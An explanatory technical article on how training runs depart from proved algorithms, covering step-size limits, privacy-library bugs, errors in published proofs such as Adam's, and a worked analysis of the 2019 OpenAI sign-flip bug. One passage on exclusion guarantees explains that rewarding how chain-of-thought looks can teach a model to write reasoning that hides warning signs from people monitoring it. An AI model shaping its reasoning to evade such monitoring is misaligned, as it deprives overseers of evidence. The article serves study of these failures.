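# Implementation bugs that separate a proved training algorithm from the actual training run

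## What a proof about training covers, and what a run adds to it

A training algorithm is a procedure, written in mathematics or pseudocode, for adjusting a machine-learning model so that it gets better at a task. Researchers prove theorems about such procedures, for example that the adjustments eventually settle down, or that the finished model reveals very little about any one person whose data went into it. A training run is one execution of the procedure, using particular code, settings, data and machines, that produces one model. The theorem is about the algorithm, but the model's users depend on the run. Any difference between the algorithm and the run is a mismatch. Some mismatches are implementation bugs, where the code does something its programmers did not intend, and others are deliberate choices.

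### The vocabulary of training

A model such as a neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training is a search for weights that give a low loss, where the loss is a formula that turns the model's mistakes on the training examples into a single number. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) gives the textbook case, in which the loss is the average squared distance between the model's outputs and the right answers.

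The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope, computes the slopes again and repeats. One step replaces the weights w with w − η∇f(w), where f is the loss, ∇f is its gradient and η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Somebody has to choose η. Training is slow if it is too small, and the weights can grow without bound if it is too large.

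Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes too much computation on a large dataset. Real runs therefore use stochastic gradient descent, in which each step draws a small random batch of examples and uses the gradient for that batch alone. The batch gradient is noisy, but if the draws are independent and every example is equally likely to be chosen, its average over all possible batches equals the full gradient. This makes it an unbiased estimate, a property that Weissmann's proofs for the method rely on.

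Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of correct answers. The model attempts a task, a piece of code or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and one attempt from start to score is called an episode.

### If the conditions hold

A theorem about training guarantees that the run or the model has a certain property if certain conditions hold. These conditions are the proof's assumptions, and they tend to be quite specific.

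Weissmann's basic theorem on gradient descent requires a smooth loss, which means that there is a number L such that moving the weights by some distance never changes the gradient by more than L times that distance. It also requires a fixed step size between 0 and 2/L. Under these conditions, if the weights settle anywhere, they settle at a point where the gradient is zero.

The limit 2/L comes out of a short inequality, the descent lemma, which Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, restate in slightly different letters:

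f(new w) ≤ f(old w) − η(1 − ηL/2) · ‖∇f(old w)‖²

Here ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. When η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive, so every step lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero. Above 2/L the bracket is negative, and the inequality only limits how much the loss can rise, without implying that it will.

Gradient descent can diverge when its step size exceeds a limit set by the curvature of the loss. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple bowl-shaped loss whose curvature in its steepest direction is 20. The limit on the step size η is 2 divided by that curvature, or 0.1. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom in the steep direction by 1 − 20η. With a step size of 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the weights switch sides at each step but get closer to the bottom.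 With 0.11, it is −1.2, and after fifty steps the weights are about 9,000 times as far from the bottom as when they started.

Neural networks behave differently. When Cohen and colleagues trained them by gradient descent, the steepest curvature kept climbing until it reached 2/η, the very edge of what the theorem allows, and then hovered there or just above. The loss jumped about from step to step and yet kept falling over longer stretches. Regis and Chewi describe the classical condition as routinely violated in practice. Obeying it is possible but slow: in one of the 2021 comparisons, a step size small enough to stay within the limit needed 3,700 steps, where a larger one needed 1,000. (Those experiments used the whole dataset at every step, which hardly anyone does. With random batches the curvature does not level off at a fixed value, and the picture is murkier.)

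So breaking the same condition ruins training on the bowl but does no visible harm to the networks. A run that violates a theorem's conditions can still be good, but the theorem doesn't apply to it, so trusting the run requires some other reason, such as a different theorem or a measurement. For the same reason, a run that looks healthy is no evidence that the conditions held.

### Four kinds of guarantee

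The theorem above guarantees that training converges to a low point of the loss only in the sense that the gradient there is zero. Such a point may be a shallow dip with much deeper ones elsewhere, or a saddle, which is a low point in one direction and a high point in another. Convergence theorems are also sensitive to small changes in the method. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) tabulates nine methods against three conditions on the loss, and has no theorem for nine of the twenty-seven combinations. It has one for plain stochastic gradient descent under all three conditions. Adding momentum, a common technique that carries part of the previous step over into the next, may change only a line or so of code, but the handbook covers the resulting method under only one of the three.

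An optimality guarantee is stronger, because it makes the result the best possible for the stated objective. Garrigos and Gower give a condition that is enough for this, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It requires a positive number μ such that, for every w,

f(w) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖² / 2μ

where f* is the lowest value the loss can approach. Put a zero gradient on the right and the gap on the left has to be zero as well, so any point where the gradient vanishes is a best point. Least squares, the method for fitting a straight line to data, satisfies the inequality. Garrigos and Gower warn that it is a rather strong requirement, and for wide enough neural networks it typically holds only within bounded regions of the weights. "Best" also means best for the objective that the code actually contains, which in one OpenAI run of 2019 was the opposite of the intended one.

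Privacy guarantees concern what the model gives away. The standard version is differential privacy, which Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, define as follows. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set A of possible outcomes of the randomised procedure M. Then

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ negligible, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1. This limit has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one person, including pairs that nobody will ever collect. Each run uses only one dataset, so a single successful run cannot establish the limit. The proof establishes it, but the proof applies to the run only if the code adds the noise that the proof assumed. Code often fails to do this. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source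 privacy libraries and found 13 violations. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists "privacy hazards", the common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

The remaining kind is exclusion, a guarantee that a given signal never influences the reward. The signal is usually the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. If the reward depends on how that text looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and people who read it for warning signs lose their evidence. Exclusion requires that, for a fixed task and answer, changing the reasoning does not change the reward. Training still makes reasoning that leads to good answers more common. Exclusion only keeps any judgement of the reasoning itself out of the reward.

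An exclusion guarantee is almost trivial to prove, since a function cannot depend on an input it never receives. The difficulty is in making sure the code withholds that input. Anthropic described a failure to do this in an April 2026 assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company's practice is not to train against chains of thought, but a technical error had given reward code access to them in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

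A failure to converge is often visible in the loss curve, but the loss can fall as expected even when privacy or exclusion fails, so those failures require a separate check.

### The layers between theorem and model

Seven layers separate a theorem from a finished model, and a mismatch can enter at any of them.

1. The proof: it may contain an error, or skip a step that does not hold.
2. The published algorithm: the pseudocode in the paper may differ from the procedure that the proof analyses.
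3. The settings: somebody may choose a step size, batch size or noise level outside the range that the theorem allows.
4. The source code: it may compute a different loss or gradient from the one in the algorithm.
5. The reward code: it may score the wrong thing, or read something that it should not.
6. The split across machines: a large run divides its work among thousands of chips, and the software may combine their partial results wrongly.
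7. The arithmetic: chips round their numbers, and the same additions in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

The top layers get less scrutiny than one might expect. *ProofLoom* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for translating published optimisation proofs into the proof-checking language Lean, notes that the convergence guarantees in this literature rest mainly on peer review. Published proofs also tend to compress many connections into a few steps, which can hide errors. In *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020) wrote a machine-checked proof of a classic textbook result in learning theory, meaning that a program verified every step. The result was true, but several published accounts of it had errors and many left out details.

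A machine-checked proof settles the first layer if the formal statement is the one people care about. By itself, it establishes nothing about the layers below, and computer scientists have long disputed how useful even a proof about the code is in practice.

For the lower levels of the software, the best evidence comes from collections of real bugs. *torchtest2* (2026) introduces a tool that checks a model written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, before training starts. The paper also sorts two public collections of bugs by whether such a tool could catch them. One collection holds nine bugs that raise no error message, and the tool could not catch six of them. The other holds 18, of which it could not catch 15. Most of these 21 uncaught bugs, out of 27 in total, were in the code around the model: the training loop, the data pipeline, the software that distributes work across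 machines, or the underlying framework. The collections are small and can include only bugs that somebody noticed, but they suggest that a careful reading of the model's own code would miss most bugs.

Silent bugs also occur in the machine layer. *TTrace* (2025) reproduces 11 past ones from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for training large models. It also reports three new ones in the latest stable releases, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

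Even if a run has no bugs, the theorem may not describe how the model behaves on new inputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, always found it at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. This is a different gap, between the training examples and all other inputs, which Weissmann calls generalisation and sets aside.

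### Bugs, wrong settings and accepted approximations

A bug is a mismatch between the code and what its programmers meant. *torchtest2* lists a typical one, in which a program shuffles the inputs and the labels independently, so that each example ends up with some other example's answer. A wrong setting is a value that the theorem does not allow, such as 0.11 in place of 0.09 on the bowl, even though the code does what its programmers meant. An accepted approximation is a departure that people know about and have decided to tolerate. Every run has at least one, which is rounding. Theorems are about real numbers, and Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) point out in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* that a real number is an infinite object that no computer can store.

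A bug, a wrong setting or an approximation can each take a run outside a theorem's conditions, and the remedies differ. Programmers fix a bug or change a setting, but an approximation usually stays, so someone has to argue that its effect is small or prove a new theorem that allows for it. The categories also overlap. For example, a step size above 2/L is a wrong setting under the classical theorem, but people who train neural networks generally accept it as an approximation.

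Bugs are the hardest mismatches to deal with because nobody has written them down. Some crash the program, which makes them easy to notice. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts these with silent bugs, which let the program keep running but give wrong results. A silent error is a mismatch of any kind that neither stops the run nor raises an error message. Searching for silent bugs automatically is difficult because there is no universal test of a correct result, since what counts as correct depends on the function and its inputs.

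A wrong gradient can make training stall, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. Selsam and colleagues observe that these other causes are so common that developers tend to blame one of them, so a real bug can remain indefinitely. They give the example of Theano, a machine-learning library that had been in development for almost a decade when a user reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The team ran experiments and compared the behaviour with that of other systems before agreeing that Theano probably had a bug. When Selsam and colleagues wrote, nobody had found the cause or worked out which other models it affected.

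## The 2019 OpenAI run that trained for the opposite of its goal

Some bugs let training run normally and change only the goal it optimizes for. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case, which happened at OpenAI in 2019, in one paragraph near the end. An exact theorem describes the best model the paper's method could produce, so we can work out how far the theorem still applied once the code had a bug.

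### The run

The team was fine-tuning GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change how it behaves. The main experiments used a version with 774 million weights. In the relevant task, the model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to make these continuations positive and happy.

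No formula can measure how happy a piece of writing is, so the team paid people to judge it. These labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from their choices to give any continuation a score r, and reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores. When the code was correct and the training used 5,000 human choices, labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

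When the team trained a model only on a sentiment score, it produced high-scoring strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". So they added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from the original GPT-2 and keeps the text close to ordinary English.

Then a refactor, meant to reorganise the code without changing what it does, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a reversed reward normally leads to incoherent text, but this bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it pursued negative sentiment. The labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful. Explicit text was therefore at the bottom of the scale, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers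 were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the bug in almost the same words. Neither account includes the faulty code.

### The best policy for a given reward

Fix one opening. Let ρ(y) be the probability that the original GPT-2 continues it with the text y, and π(y) the probability that the model in training does. Each of these distributions is called a policy. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average, over the new model's own output, of

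R(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The logarithm is positive for any continuation that the new model favours more than the old one did. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖ρ), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the price of drifting. The whole objective is then

J(π) = average of r under π − β · KL(π‖ρ)

The policy that maximises J has an exact formula:

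π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all continuations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is best, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and the terms in ρ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* alone maximises J. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for this optimum, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π*. The best policy consists of the original model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls the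 result the "reward-tilted reference".

Training moves the policy toward π* but may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples continuations, scores them and shifts the policy a little at a time. On a test task with a known reward function, they could estimate the optimum and compare the trained model with it. After two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the model was still well short of the optimum, though more training closed most of the gap.

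### Four combinations of signs

A sign error can affect r, the penalty or both, which makes four possible objectives.

| What the code maximises | Best policy | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| r − β log(π/ρ) | ρ · exp(r/β), rescaled | fluent, with high scores |
| −r − β log(π/ρ) | ρ · exp(−r/β), rescaled | fluent, with the worst scores |
| r + β log(π/ρ) | all probability on one very unlikely string | gibberish |
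| −r + β log(π/ρ) | all probability on one very unlikely string | gibberish |

The derivation doesn't depend on what r measures, so it also proves the second row, where −r replaces r. The penalty still keeps the model writing ordinary English, but within that limit, training now favors whatever the labelers liked least.

In the last two rows the derivation breaks down, because the code pays the model for drifting. KL(π‖ρ) is a convex function of π, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes in proving that the correct objective is concave. A concave objective is shaped like a hill, with its best point at the top. Adding the divergence instead of subtracting it turns the hill into a bowl, and the highest point of a bowl is somewhere on its edge. Here the extreme points are the policies that give a single continuation all the probability. A policy of that kind earns

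±r(y) + β log( 1/ρ(y) )

so the less likely the continuation was under the original model, the more it earns.

The second term can be very large. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens at each of 24 positions, so at least one continuation must have a probability of 1 in 50,257²⁴ or less, and the natural logarithm of 50,257²⁴ is about 260. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study of the code that OpenAI later released, gives a starting β of 0.15 for this task, so the bonus for the least likely continuation is at least 39. The team had scaled r to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's continuations, so a bonus of 39 would outweigh almost any score, positive or negative.

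PPO would probably never find that string, since it learns only from text the model generates. But once the model starts to drift, the reversed penalty rewards it for going further. In some runs, including the sentiment runs, the team let the program adjust β automatically, which would have made this worse. The program raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This is meant to keep the divergence near the target, but with the sign reversed, it increases the bonus for drifting when the model has already drifted too far.

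### An example with three continuations

Suppose an opening has only three possible continuations: a plain one with ρ = 0.90 and r = 0, a cheerful one with ρ = 0.09 and r = 1, and an explicit one with ρ = 0.01 and r = −2.

If we flip the reward, keep the penalty and set β = 0.5, the factors exp(−r/β) are 1, 0.135 and 54.6. Multiplying them by ρ gives 0.9, 0.012 and 0.546, which sum to 1.458. Dividing 0.546 by that total gives the explicit continuation a probability of about 37%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

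| Policy | Plain | Cheerful | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Correct reward, β = 0.5 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.01% |
| Flipped reward, β = 0.5 | 61.7% | 0.8% | 37.4% |
| Correct reward, β = 0.2 | 6.3% | 93.7% | under 0.001% |
| Flipped reward, β = 0.2 | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 99.6% |

Lowering β makes training optimize the score more strongly. With the correct reward, this raises the cheerful continuation from 9% to 94%. With the flipped reward, it raises the explicit continuation from 1% to over 99%, which resembles what the OpenAI team found when they woke up.

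Suppose we add a fourth continuation, a string of nonsense with ρ = 10⁻³⁰ and r = 0. If the code subtracts the penalty, the nonsense remains negligible for either sign of r. If the code adds it, then at β = 0.5 a policy that always writes the nonsense earns about 34.5, compared with at most 4.3 for a policy that always writes one of the other three.

### How the two changes could have cancelled

The penalty must still have been working in the normal direction, because the model wrote fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues seem at first to describe the fourth row of the sign table, where both r and the penalty are reversed, but training with both reversed produces gibberish.

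The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, including the penalty, which is the quantity that PPO receives as its reward. Flipping R alone gives −r + β log(π/ρ), and the text falls apart, just as they say it usually would. If the bug also flipped the penalty inside R, the result is

−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

which is the second row. The penalty changed sign twice and so ended up where it started, while r changed sign once.

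This explanation is inferred from the wording and the outcome. In a 2024 video script, Jai and Writer, two pseudonymous contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, reach the same explanation. They think it plausible that somebody deleted a single minus sign from a variable that the program used in both places, and say that OpenAI has never revealed the exact details.

These sign errors are easy to make because the correct sign depends on where a term appears. In *Lecture 4* of the same course, Lambert shows two common layouts. Programs subtract the penalty when it is part of the reward, which training maximises, and add it when it is part of the loss, which training minimises. A programmer who moves the penalty from one to the other without changing its sign reverses its effect.

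Even the careful Hugging Face study contains such a slip. Its description defines the penalty for each token as β times the log ratio and then adds it to the score, whereas the 2019 paper subtracts it. Anyone who implemented that description literally would get the result in the third row of the table. The study's own code closely reproduces OpenAI's learning curves, so the mistake is presumably only in the prose.

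The 2019 paper has one too. Its equation 1 is the loss for training the reward model:

loss(r) = average of log( exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) )

Here x is the opening, the yᵢ are the four continuations and y_b is the one the labeler picked. The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's pick. Training minimises the loss, so there should be a minus sign in front of the logarithm, but the printed equation has none. Code that followed it literally would train the reward model to give the labelers' favourites the lowest scores, which would reverse the preferences before GPT-2's fine-tuning began. The real code almost certainly had the minus sign, since the correct runs produced good results. A programmer working from the paper could spot the problem at the first step, because if the four scores start out nearly equal, the correct loss begins near log 4, or 1.39,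 and the printed one begins near −1.39.

### What a proof would have guaranteed

If someone had proved that PPO always reaches the optimum for whatever reward function it receives, the theorem would still have held despite the bug. Applied to the code that actually ran, it would have guaranteed that training reached ρ · exp(−r/β), and a better optimiser would have produced a more reliably explicit model.

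Checking the theorem's conditions would not have exposed the fault either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, states the theorem for a fixed reward function and a reference policy that gives some probability to every response the trained policy might produce. The negative of a reward function is also a reward function, so the faulty run met these conditions just as a correct run would have. The fault was in the program, whose reward value did not match the r in the theorem.

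More human feedback would not have helped. The team proposed that labelers should have been able to stop the run, which suggests that labelers were reading its output as it trained. When labels are collected during training, the published method retrains the reward model 19 times on fresh labels. Each time labelers correctly rejected explicit text, the reward model would have scored such text lower, and the flipped sign would have made the training push harder towards it. Jai and Writer describe the same loop.

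### Checks that would have caught it

A refactor should leave the code's behaviour unchanged, so the easiest check is to run the old and new versions on the same saved continuations and compare the rewards. A flipped sign would show up in the first reward. Hugging Face's team did something similar when they rewrote OpenAI's program for a different software library. They saved the original's queries, responses and rewards, and compared training statistics after two passes of updates. The comparison was sensitive enough to reveal that the two libraries place one tiny constant differently in the optimiser.

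A calculation by hand would also have been enough. Take r = 1, a log ratio of 2 and β = 0.1. The correct R is 0.8, and the other three sign combinations give −1.2, 1.2 and −0.8, so one example tells all four apart. The log ratio in the test must not be zero, though. At the start of training the new model is identical to the old one, every log ratio is zero, and a test on a fresh model would miss a reversed penalty. (A gradient check would miss the whole bug, because the code computes the correct gradient of the wrong objective.)

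The usual training metrics would have been little help in detecting the bug. Lambert's checklist for PPO covers the size of the policy updates, the statistics of the reward signal, the error of the network that predicts rewards, and the KL divergence. These measure whether optimisation is going smoothly, and it was. Lambert says that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model, but the flipped policy in the example above, at β = 0.2, has a divergence of only about 4.6, less than half the 10 that Ziegler and colleagues deliberately allowed their sentiment models to reach.

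The bug would have shown up in the reward model's score before any later code changed it. That score would have fallen steadily while the flipped reward rose. A short trial on the team's test task, which uses an automatic sentiment classifier instead of human labelers, would have shown the same thing.

The published method also has human labelers compare the current model directly with the original. While collecting labels during training, it regularly shows them two continuations from each model and records how often the current model wins. If the two models were equally good, the current model would win five or fewer of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. A rule that automatically halts the run at that point would work even if everyone at OpenAI were asleep.

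Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production when something looks wrong. With it, any labeler could have stopped the training run. They could have done so quickly, since OpenAI put the usual delay between generating a sample and receiving its label at about 30 minutes. The safeguard would also have been easy to add, because the program already paused whenever labels ran short.

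The cord works best when the output is as blatantly bad as it was here. On the ordinary sentiment task, two labelers shown the same four continuations agreed on the best one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If the flipped goal had produced text that was only slightly gloomy, a single labeler would have had little reason to pull the cord, and the win rate over many comparisons would have been a better way to detect the bug.

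A team today also can't count on a sign error to produce obvious gibberish. Lambert reports that several training recipes from 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty, so they have no penalty sign to get wrong. But Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to keep the model close to where it started, even without a penalty. If the reward comes from a program that marks answers right or wrong, flipping its sign could well produce a model that writes clear, well-organised solutions that are wrong.

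## Checking the proof against the published algorithm and the run's settings

The first two checks need only the paper and a record of the run's settings. One compares the proof with the printed algorithm, and the other compares the settings with the theorem's conditions.

### Is the algorithm in the proof the one in the paper?

The best evidence on how often the two differ comes from *ProofLoom*, a system of AI agents that rewrites published optimisation proofs in Lean. In September 2026 its developers reported on 33 algorithms: 22 from a 2020 textbook by Guanghui Lan, eight from research papers and three from research notes. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so when the agents got stuck, they went back to the source to check whether the error was their own. They found 28 discrepancies in the sources, affecting 22 of the 33 algorithms, including all eight from research papers.

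Some of the 28 are wrong formulas or gaps in an argument. In others the proof is about a different procedure from the printed one, as with MARS, an optimiser for large models published in 2025. At each step MARS computes a corrected gradient c and mixes it into a running average m, the momentum. First it clips c, which means that if c is longer than 1, the algorithm shrinks it to length 1. The printed update is

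new m = βm + (1 − β) · Clip(c, 1)

but the proof of the lemma about momentum works with

new m = βm + (1 − β) · c

With m = 0, c = 2 and β = 1/2, the algorithm gives 1/2 and the proof gives 1. The paper's assumptions allow c to be longer than 1. The Lean version repairs the lemma by assuming that c is never longer than 1, which a team can check by logging the length of c. The repaired lemma applies to the run if clipping never took effect. Otherwise, the run needs a new proof that accounts for the part of c that clipping removed.

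The MARS paper also drops a factor when simplifying the formula for one of the method's parameters, and a programmer might copy the simplified version. In the developers' example, the simplified formula gives 1/2, while the original gives 1/4.

SPIDER, a method from 2018, has two options. Option II uses step sizes that adapt to the gradient and returns one of the points it visited, chosen uniformly at random. Option I has a stopping test and a different rule for what to return. The main theorem is stated for Option I, but its proof is about Option II. A team that implemented Option I and cited the guarantee would have no proof for what it ran. The rule for what to return matters because a bound on a randomly chosen point is a bound on the average over all the points, and the last point can be worse than the average.

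In the paper on PAGE (2021) the algorithm is right and the number of steps is wrong. The theorem allows any step size η up to a maximum η_max, and says that the expected length of the gradient will be at most ε after

T = 2Δ / (ε² · η_max)

steps, where Δ is how far the loss starts above its lowest value. Smaller steps need more of them, yet this T stays the same however small η is. The developers' counterexample uses the loss x²/2, starting at x = 1, with η_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, for which the formula gives 100 steps. If the team picks η = 0.001, each step multiplies x by 0.999, and after 100 steps x is still above 0.9. The gradient here is x itself, so it is nine times the promised size. Putting η in the formula in place of η_max gives 100,000 steps, which is more than enough.

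The theorem for another optimiser, Lion, has a similar gap. It sets upper limits on the step size and a momentum parameter but no lower limits, so as written it allows steps so small that the model hardly changes. The developers acknowledge that the notation may have been shorthand for "of this order".

They also note that a discrepancy doesn't always make the final theorem false. Their repair of one proof in Lan's book gives a slightly stronger guarantee than the printed one. Other cases are worse, such as a corollary in the book that sets a limit of 57 on a quantity that reaches about 68 in their counterexample.

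For anyone writing code, the most dangerous errors are those in the printed algorithm. One update rule in the book assigns the wrong quantity to the next point, and on the loss x²/2 a program that followed it literally would start at 1 and stay there. In the first version of a 2025 paper on PULM-DGD, a method for machines that share results over a changing network, a term in the update has the wrong sign. With two machines and a simple loss, the average squared gradient is above 618, while the theorem's bound is 0.09. A later version has the correct sign, so it is worth looking for revisions and errata before anything else.

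Lean checked the proofs, but the developers relied partly on language models to judge whether each Lean statement matched the paper, which they list as a limitation. The small examples above don't depend on that judgement, because a reader can redo them by hand. A reader can also check a paper that nobody has formalised by putting the same numbers into the pseudocode and into the first line of the proof that contains the update, then comparing the results.

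### The step-size limit

Once the proof and the algorithm agree, the next question is whether the run's settings meet the theorem's conditions. The limit of 2/L on the step size, which the first section illustrated on a bowl, follows from one line of algebra. Take f(x) = Lx²/2. Its gradient is Lx, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηLx = (1 − ηL) · x

The distance from zero shrinks only if 1 − ηL is between −1 and 1, so η must be between 0 and 2/L. At η = 1.9/L the factor is −0.9 and x converges to zero, while at η = 2.1/L it is −1.1 and x diverges.

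The step-size limit depends on the update rule. Cohen and colleagues calculate it for the two common kinds of momentum. With a momentum parameter of 0.9, Polyak momentum raises the limit to 3.8/L, while Nesterov momentum lowers it to about 1.36/L. A step size of 1.9/L therefore works with plain gradient descent and Polyak momentum but diverges with Nesterov momentum. In PyTorch, a single flag switches between the two kinds of momentum.

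L is a known constant for this toy loss, but a neural network's curvature depends on its weights, so it changes during training. When Cohen and colleagues trained one image network with extremely small steps, its maximum curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the largest step size the theorem would allow fell from 0.32 to 0.0009.

At ordinary step sizes, the curvature rises to about 2/η and hovers there, a regime that Cohen and colleagues call the edge of stability. Cutting the step size restores the safety margin only briefly. When they cut it from 0.01 to 0.0067 in the middle of a run, the curvature immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new, higher 2/η.

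According to *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2025 that training on random batches also settles near an edge of stability, but the curvature that matters is the curvature along the batch gradients.

Measuring curvature in a large model used to take too much compute. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, propose a substitute, the smallest step size that would make the loss rise on the next step. They take the update the optimiser is about to apply, double or halve its size until the loss switches between falling and rising, and narrow down the switching point. This takes little compute, usually five or six evaluations of the loss. They used it on saved copies of OLMo-2, an open language model with up to 7 billion weights, and found that curvature keeps rising during training at that scale too.

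Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested language models of up to 787 million weights during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They froze the run at a given point, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation at that point, and simulated training on the approximation. In one example the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the run was close to the limit of stability. This was common, except when the learning rate became small, as it does at the end of most schedules, or when the batches were small enough.

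To get that far, they had to remove another problem. In every run, the approximation had negative curvature in some directions, so it curved downwards like the top of a hill. In those directions L is negative, so the factor 1 − ηL is above 1 for every positive η, and no step size is small enough to bring it below 1.

So we can conclude little about a typical language-model run from the classical theorem. The measurement from Kalra and colleagues is more useful. If the actual step size is below the measured one, the next step won't raise the loss on the data tested. This follows from the definition of the measured step size, without any assumption about curvature, but it holds for only one step.

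### Adam's faulty proof

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x ← x − α · m / (√v + ε)

Here g is the batch gradient, α is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how quickly older gradients fade from each average. Dividing by √v gives larger steps to weights whose gradients have been small.

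Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a convergence proof. They claimed that the average regret per step goes to zero, where regret is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), which first appeared in 2018, identified an error in the proof. The proof assumes that the effective step size, α/√v, never grows. That is true of plain gradient descent with a shrinking α. In Adam, v is a running average of squared gradients, so it falls once a large gradient fades from the average, and the effective step size can grow.

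The counterexample in "On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" keeps x between −1 and 1 and repeatedly gives Adam the gradients C, −1, −1, where C is greater than 2. The losses over each cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best point is −1. With C = 3 and β₁ = 0, the paper's formula β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) gives 0.1. Once v has settled into a cycle, the steps are:

| Gradient | v | Adam's move, as a multiple of α |
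|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 towards −1 |
| −1 | 1.72 | 0.76 towards +1 |
| −1 | 1.07 | 0.97 towards +1 |

In each cycle Adam moves 0.68α in the wrong direction, and it ends up at +1, the worst point available. Plain gradient descent would move α in the right direction. The large gradient is the informative one, but it also inflates v, which shrinks that step, and little of it remains in v by the next step.

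Training runs normally use β₂ = 0.999, not 0.1. At 0.999, v hardly changes within a cycle, and on the same gradients Adam moves 0.52α per cycle towards −1, the correct direction. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a sequence of losses on which Adam fails. Their construction makes the large gradient bigger and rarer, and for β₂ = 0.999 it has to arrive only about once in a thousand steps.

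The standard settings all satisfy β₁ < √β₂. Most libraries default to β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with 0.9 and 0.95.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so that the effective step size can't grow. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that its proof also had a problem, because it treats settings as equal when they can change from step to step. The agents in *ProofLoom* found a gap of this kind in the 2018 version of the proof. The theorem allows β₁ to go from 0.9 to 0 and back to 0.9, which makes one inequality in the proof fail. The 2019 revision acknowledges a missing factor and states a different bound.

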